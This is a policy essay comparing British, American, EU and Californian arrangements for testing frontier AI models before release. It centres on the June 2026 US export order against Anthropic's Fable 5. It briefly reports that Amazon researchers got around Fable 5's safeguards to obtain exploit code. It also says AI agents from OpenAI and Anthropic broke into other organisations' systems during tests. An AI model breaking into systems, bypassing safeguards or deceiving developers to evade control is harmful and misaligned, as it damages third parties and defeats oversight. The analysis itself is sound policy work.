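Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines three competing AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Reaching the end of this period early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Moving faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three laboratories' stakes, partly because it leaves less time for safety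 research.

Each laboratory gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's main scenario, the laboratories race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three in their joint interest, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

Most of the pressure to race comes from the prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time, by 0.083. If each laboratory counted only a third of the danger and were driven by impatience alone, it would refuse the delay only if the reduction were less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the fear of losing to a rival.

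In this model the accord does not slow the race, because it does not limit the computing power used for capability research. Its audits could still reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. But if every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed share, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly follow.

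The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend on assumed inputs, which Gan describes as a scenario rather than an estimate. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the laboratories in the model would not choose the assumed research share, however strong the competition. The model also leaves out benefits to customers and harm to everyone outside the laboratories, so the 69-month pace is best for the companies but not necessarily for society. The accord sets no limit on speed, so the finding that it does not slow anyone follows almost directly.

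The reasoning about rivals is more useful than the numbers. A two-week delay costs a company much more if its competitors launch in that time, so competition raises *c*. A rule that delayed every company would lower *c* for each of them, but a bilateral agreement cannot do this because it covers one company at a time.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

The strongest pressure on a developer so far came from outside any testing agreement. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping the company attack Fable's safeguards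 in the weeks before the launch.

#### The trigger

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

David Sacks, giving the government's side, said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the technique made a cyber weapon operable. A senior official also said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

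Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It later reported that eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers. But Anthropic was testing a claim against itself, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

#### The order and its effect

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prohibiting it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

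Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order which stated that nothing in its section on pre-release review authorised a mandatory licence for new models. The Commerce Department had now imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

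#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

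The letter cited a regulation on exports for use by military intelligence, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems. The regulation covers users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

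It is harder to say whether someone who types a request to a model and reads the reply has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone using Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

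The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this to working out a program's source code from its runnable version. That is also possible, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version inside the United States as an export.

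Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He called its authority plausible, partly because the rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for an attack. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Legislators would have had little reason to do that if existing law clearly covered it. The letter's legal basis therefore looks weak for ordinary users, but stronger for any foreign employees who handled the weights.

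Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had followed the notice process that the law on emerging technology requires, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the licence requirement removed. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government five days later.

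#### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

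The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The company also made commitments to the government that go further than any published memorandum. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It would quickly notify officials of serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and set aside significant computing power for government testing and research.

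According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The memoranda have no such consequence for a breach. The government had shown that *L* in the formula could be very large and had told the company what would bring the penalty back.

But Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the restrictions were not a punishment for refusing to be tested. According to Sacks, they were a punishment for refusing to act on a weakness that another company found afterwards. If cooperating with testers does not protect developers from this kind of penalty, they have less reason to cooperate. A developer might even decide that it is safer from a letter like Lutnick's if officials know less about its model.

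### Coercion without legal process

One objection to this kind of pressure is that it lets officials control companies without the safeguards of a law. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thought that if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write the standards and the procedure.

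The main reply is that a dangerous model can do harm while officials hold hearings. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for a fast, broad suspension, in which the government stops the export first and settles the technical arguments later. On this view, export controls are meant to cover AI models that are useful to both civilians and attackers.

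That is a good argument for an emergency power to act first, but it does not explain why officials gave so little evidence afterwards or why the company had no published standard to meet. Just Security offered a more practical defence, that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may have had no option except one-off private letters. If so, the lack of a law made the government's intervention cruder than it needed to be.

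#### Whether the government was retaliating

Some critics suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

EFF argues that the earlier supply-chain designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to change its terms. It joined the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and three other groups in *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which supported Anthropic's lawsuit over that designation. Retaliation may also have played some part in the export letter, but the public evidence, including the injunction in that lawsuit, does not establish it. The letter had a specific trigger, which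 came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government lifted the controls fairly quickly.

#### The free-speech argument

EFF also objects more broadly because it considers software a form of speech. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption programs and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. It argues that people now need AI models to write, research and communicate, so restricting access to the best ones also restricts expression.

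The government could answer that it was controlling what Fable 5 could do to other people's computers, not the ideas anyone expressed with it. That distinction is reasonable for code that breaks into a system, but weaker for an order that took a general-purpose model away from everyone, including people who used it to write essays.

*Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay by speechmap, argues that this answer reveals a gap in the law. American courts look for officials who set out to suppress expression, and nobody here seems to have done so. Amazon reported a weakness, the government reacted, and Anthropic tightened its filters. Fable 5 still ended up refusing more lawful questions than before, and no official had to defend that outcome. This description of the problem seems right, though a private company is free to filter its own product and would often do so without any pressure.

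#### Requests that are hard to refuse

A request can be harder to challenge than an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It released the model only to a small group of vetted partners and gave the partners' details to the authorities.

OpenAI may have agreed that the delay was sensible. But the government had just forced its main rival to switch off two models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Under the formula, a company in that position complies even if nobody threatens it, because its estimates of *q* and *L* have gone up. The White House used the same method in September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

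A government can make a request quickly, and a request leaves little for a court to review. A company that receives an order can ask a judge whether the law allows it, as Legion Legaltech did over the export letter. OpenAI received only a request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly wrote only that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

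## The same tasks under statute

Two laws in force in late 2026 require some of what the agreements make voluntary. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and it lets officials examine a model and sometimes keep it off the market. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is much less strict. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but it gives officials no right to test their models.

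### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products, have applied since 2 August 2025. According to European Commission guidance, these duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including American developers.

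The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these companies. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, they must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against hackers and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission counts hacking and loss of control among the systemic risks.

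The law also covers how officials learn that a model exists, which the agreements leave open. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk condition. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive long before a launch. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk.

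### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It has four main powers:

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance (Article 91, European Commission).
2. It can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, and can require the developer to provide access (Article 92, European Commission).
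3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93, European Commission).
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses any of these requests or supplies misleading information (Article 101, European Commission).

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, that would be €900 million. The same limit applies if a company refuses access or ignores a recall, so the "requests" in Article 93 are backed by fines.

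*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's procedural rules, sets out a much clearer right of access than the "priority technical access" in Google DeepMind's British memorandum. The Commission must specify the form of access and a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did.

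The same rules include an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law. If a dangerous model came from a developer that had followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on its ordinary power to request a restriction or withdrawal.

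EU law gives companies protections that Anthropic lacked when it received the American export letter in June 2026. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This is fairly close to how AISI works with companies, except that the Commission can use those powers if the talks fail.

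The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the office had written to more than 30 companies by 1 September. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

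The most relevant requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report of 14 October. The AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer, while a British or American tester could only ask again. No fine or withdrawal appears to have followed by early December.

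Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both companies' agents misbehaved during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that some internal uses of a model count as placing it on the market. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion may not help the company.

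The attack also exposed a weakness in reporting. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce it until August.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

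The AI Act is vague about what good testing or a sufficient safety plan looks like. Independent experts therefore drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

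The safety chapter is much more specific than any published memorandum. A developer that signs must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model launches, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. It must normally bring in independent evaluators. It must also make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it, and within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

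*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the code. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters most for testing, and objected to the copyright rules. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

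Meta was still subject to the law after it refused to sign the code. Christoph points out that the Commission has promised to send companies outside the code more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Meta had to weigh that extra scrutiny against the burden of the code's terms. The signatories of the American accord of September 2026 face no similar choice, because no federal law applies to a company that stays out.

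The code's success is easy to overstate, because several signatories already published safety frameworks and used outside testers, and so may have given up little by signing. The law changed the consequences for a signatory that stops doing these things.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers that also had, together with their affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

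These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

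When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries cover models that the public has not yet seen, but officials do not receive the models themselves.

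Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without triggering that part of the definition. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under another part, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that part applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and whether it did is debatable.

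The act protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. They can sue an employer that retaliates. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Whistleblowers matter more in California than in the EU, because state officials cannot inspect a model themselves.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication and reporting duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.003% of annual revenue for a developer earning $30 billion a year. The fine alone would rarely persuade such a company to delay a launch, so the act probably relies more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking the law.

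Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### The four arrangements side by side

The table compares what each arrangement provides on paper. The American column covers CAISI's agreements and the voluntary pre-release review.

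| | UK agreements | US agreements | EU law | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary; Google DeepMind promises access but no date | Voluntary; up to 30 days under the review | Commission can demand access, but its reach before release is uncertain | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None; the government used export controls in June 2026 | Emergency order, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
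| Penalty | None | None known | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Publication | Memoranda; AISI's reports on selected models | Announcements; few results | List of systemic-risk models; summaries of training content | Safety frameworks; a report with each new model |
| Remedies for outsiders | None in the texts | None known | Complaints to the AI Office, within limits | Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation; others can only alert the attorney general |
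| How it ends | Either side stops; one text expires after 36 months | Either side stops, as far as is known | EU legislators amend or repeal it | State legislators repeal it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down |

The EU's remedies for outsiders are limited. Anyone can complain to the AI Office, but only about an AI system that the office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Businesses that build on a model can also complain about the model itself. The AI Act gives neither group a right to compensation.

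EU law is also not clearly better at informing the public. Much of what a developer gives the AI Office stays confidential, and the office has no duty to publish its evaluations. The public may learn more about a model's hacking ability from one of AISI's voluntary reports than from all the documentation EU law requires.

### A developer that refuses

Suppose that on 1 March an American company finishes a model that can break into well-defended networks without help. The company plans to launch it worldwide on 1 April and declines every government request to test it first.

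In Britain, AISI would learn of the refusal only if it already knew the model existed. The public may not find out unless a journalist does, as happened with Mythos 5.1. A minister can phone the company the same day and criticise it publicly the next, but the agreements give ministers no power to delay the launch. Even Google DeepMind's promise of access would help little, because it sets no date.

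The American agreements offer no known remedy either. The pre-release review starts only when a developer asks whether its model is covered, so this company would not ask. But the Commerce Department could send another export letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. This is the fastest and harshest response in any of the four places, although its legal basis is doubtful.

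The Commission should already know about the model, because the company had to notify the Commission once it expected the model to cross the threshold. The company can decline an informal invitation without breaking any EU rule, but the AI Office can then demand the company's own test results and, if they are insufficient, access to the model. The company may reply that the law does not yet cover a model still in development. A court might reject that argument, but probably not before 1 April.

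The argument becomes much weaker once the model is on sale in the EU. If the company still refuses access, the Commission can treat the refusal as a breach and, if the danger is urgent, order the model off the market. In principle, such an order could take days. A fine would take at least several weeks, because the company is allowed time to reply, and it could then go to court. The Commission has not yet used either power against a developer of general-purpose models, so these times are guesses.

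California's officials may have received a summary of the risks from the company's internal use of the model. By 1 April the company must report publicly how far outside evaluators took part, so anyone can see if nobody independent tested the model. The refusal is lawful. The attorney general could sue if the company had promised government testing in its published framework and then skipped it, but the case might take years and win $1 million per violation.

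The EU is therefore the only one of the four with a legal route designed for this problem, and even that route may not be available until the day the model launches. If the company publishes the model's weights that day, by that evening it would be impossible to recall the model, because anyone could have copied them.

### Why AISI saw Mythos before the EU did

The EU has more legal power over AI developers than Britain, but Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the later Mythos 5 only in September. This suggests that legal power is not the main thing that gets testers access to models.

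The delay came even though 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups had called in May for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. In June it offered ENISA access, but the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure, Agence Europe reported. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it.

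#### ENISA's legal position

ENISA never had a right to the model. Article 92 gives the AI Office and the Commission the power to evaluate models, and does not mention ENISA. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate them, but an agency that wants a model for its own purposes still depends on the Commission or the company.

The Commission had no power to compel access until 2 August, so it could use the law for only the last 39 days of a five-month wait. Even then, Anthropic could have argued that it had not placed Mythos 5 on the EU market, because, according to Techzine, the model remained available only to approved American organisations after the American export restrictions ended. If Anthropic was offering Fable 5 in Europe, the Commission might have replied that this was the same model with stronger safeguards.

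The episode suggests that a law does little for testers before its powers take effect. It is weak evidence that statute does not work, because nobody used the statute.

#### Skill, trust or diplomacy

AISI's skill at testing explains part of the difference. It had been testing frontier models for more than two years and had built simulated networks suited to a model like Mythos, so Anthropic could expect useful findings. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI treated ENISA very differently from Anthropic under the same law. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA had also received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

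An explanation based on trust and working arrangements fits the evidence better. AISI and Anthropic already had a research partnership, and very probably confidential terms for handling unreleased models. ENISA and Anthropic had to negotiate such terms from scratch. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that these included how much access Anthropic, an American company, would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The EU is building a secure testing platform, but Techzine reported that it would not be ready until the end of 2026.

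American policy also affected access, especially in the summer. The June export restrictions came just after Anthropic had offered access, but they do not explain why AISI had the model in April and May and the EU did not. By September American policy was affecting Britain too, and neither ENISA nor AISI had received the newer Mythos 5.1.

The law may have helped the Commission finally get access to Mythos. In May, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model once its powers began, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic handed the model over within six weeks of the date those powers began. But the company had already agreed in principle in June, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers led to the handover.

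An established relationship seems to explain Britain's early access better than either side's legal texts do. But such a relationship takes years to build and depends on the company's goodwill. It will be a fairer test of the law when a developer refuses to give the Commission access to a model that is plainly on sale in the EU.

### The weaknesses of statute

#### Slow to pass and hard to update

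The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Legislators can also delay a law after passing it. In 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

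A narrower law can move much faster. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, although it followed a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A law can also leave technical details to documents that are easier to change, as the EU has done with its code and procedural rules.

Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. A small company could build a model that is very good at hacking while staying below California's limits on both computing power and revenue. The EU is better prepared for this because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users. California's technology department has to recommend updates each year from 2027, but only legislators can change the act's definitions.

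#### Short of experts

A right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without staff who know how to examine them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models had only 36 people when its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

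The Commission can hire outside experts, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its procedural rules require it to consider whether an expert has worked for a developer in the past year. This is a sensible check on independence, but it could shrink an already small pool of experts, because the best evaluators often have contracts with developers.

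AISI's advantage comes from its budget and staff, which a government could equally give to a body with legal powers, so it is not really an argument for agreements. CAISI also works without a statute, and it is short of money. Legal duties can even save testers some work, since the EU makes developers do and document much of the testing themselves.

#### Companies can stay away

A developer that dislikes a law can keep its product out of the country. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. European users then go without a useful product, and the Commission loses most of its power over the company. Someone outside the EU can still use the model to attack European networks.

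The EU is a large market, so few developers would give it up for long to avoid a test. The threat of developers staying out is more serious for a smaller country acting alone, which may be one reason Britain and Australia have preferred agreements. But agreements do not guarantee access either, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1.

#### Officials may not use their powers

The American government has treated European technology rules as an attack on its companies. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Tech Policy Press reported. The Commission could reasonably fear a trade dispute if it ordered an American model off the market. If officials are afraid to use that power, developers have little reason to comply.

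A statute at least makes that reluctance visible. The Commission has published duties, deadlines and fines, so critics can ask why it has not applied them. They cannot ask a British minister the same question, because Britain has no such rules to apply. Several organisations, including SaferAI, wrote a letter urging early use of the new powers. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The sixth month ends in early February 2027.

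## Ways to give agreements legal force

A government can give its agreements some legal force without passing a law the length of the EU's AI Act. The options range from a statute for the testing body to a better-written memorandum, and they differ mainly in what happens when a company refuses.

### A legal basis for the testers

A statute can establish the testing body, so that no minister can abolish it or change its purpose by issuing a statement. It can also give the body a right to examine models without companies' consent. American bills about CAISI have mostly done the first. The Great American AI Act, a broad federal bill that circulated as a draft in June 2026, would write CAISI into law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well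 AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

These bills would make CAISI harder to close, but not more independent. A secretary who chooses the director can still steer the center, and a founding statute doesn't stop officials from reporting informally to the White House.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the second protection. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The senators introduced the Act in September 2025. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were still pressing congressional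 leaders for a vote on their AI bill a year later.

The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure facilities and weapons experts. But CAISI has the working relationships with developers, and a new programme would have to build its own. ENISA's long negotiation with Anthropic suggests that this can be slow.

Either body would also need enough staff. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a rule that models must pass an assessment before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to enforce it. On CAISI's present budget, the tests would either delay releases or become a formality.

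In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, Britain's new Labour government said it would seek a law of this kind, placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It then signed memoranda instead. In June 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still described AISI's testing as "currently voluntary".

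A British act could be short. It would need to make developers tell AISI about forthcoming models, give AISI the right to test them before release, and guarantee that AISI can publish its findings without a minister's approval. Such an act would have settled the Mythos 5.1 case if the decision was Anthropic's own, but not if the company was following American wishes.

### A power held in reserve

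A legal backstop leaves testing voluntary as long as companies cooperate. If a developer refuses, an official can order it to provide access, and a court can penalise it for disobeying. Testers keep their informal relationships with the companies and no longer have to threaten to end them, a threat few companies would believe.

The four main federal proposals of late 2026 all differ somewhat from this approach. They make some outside checking compulsory from the start, and three reserve a separate power for models that look dangerous. The table draws on comparisons in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

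| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Leaked in October; company promised changes |
| Who examines models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
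| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards | No federal safety standard |
| How officials stop a model | Order | Refusal of approval | Order | Request to a court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Mostly overridden for frontier AI |

#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published procedure for stopping a model. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire a licensed private verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*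 (2026) sets out what would follow if something went wrong:

1. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
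3. A final order needs a written finding. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Each order would have had to state its basis and what the company must do to get it lifted. The commerce secretary's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which took Fable 5 off the market, included neither. The July bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary could not have sent another such letter on those grounds, but could still have cited a different reason, such as military use abroad.

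The fine for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. Thirty days of defiance could cost a developer $300 million for a single violation, or 1% of its annual revenue if that revenue is $30 billion. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which might worry executives more than the fine.

The procedure is an incomplete backstop for testing, though, because it takes a finding of danger, not just a refusal to be tested, to trigger it. If a company turned CAISI away, the secretary might never get the evidence for a finding except through the verifier, which the company hires.

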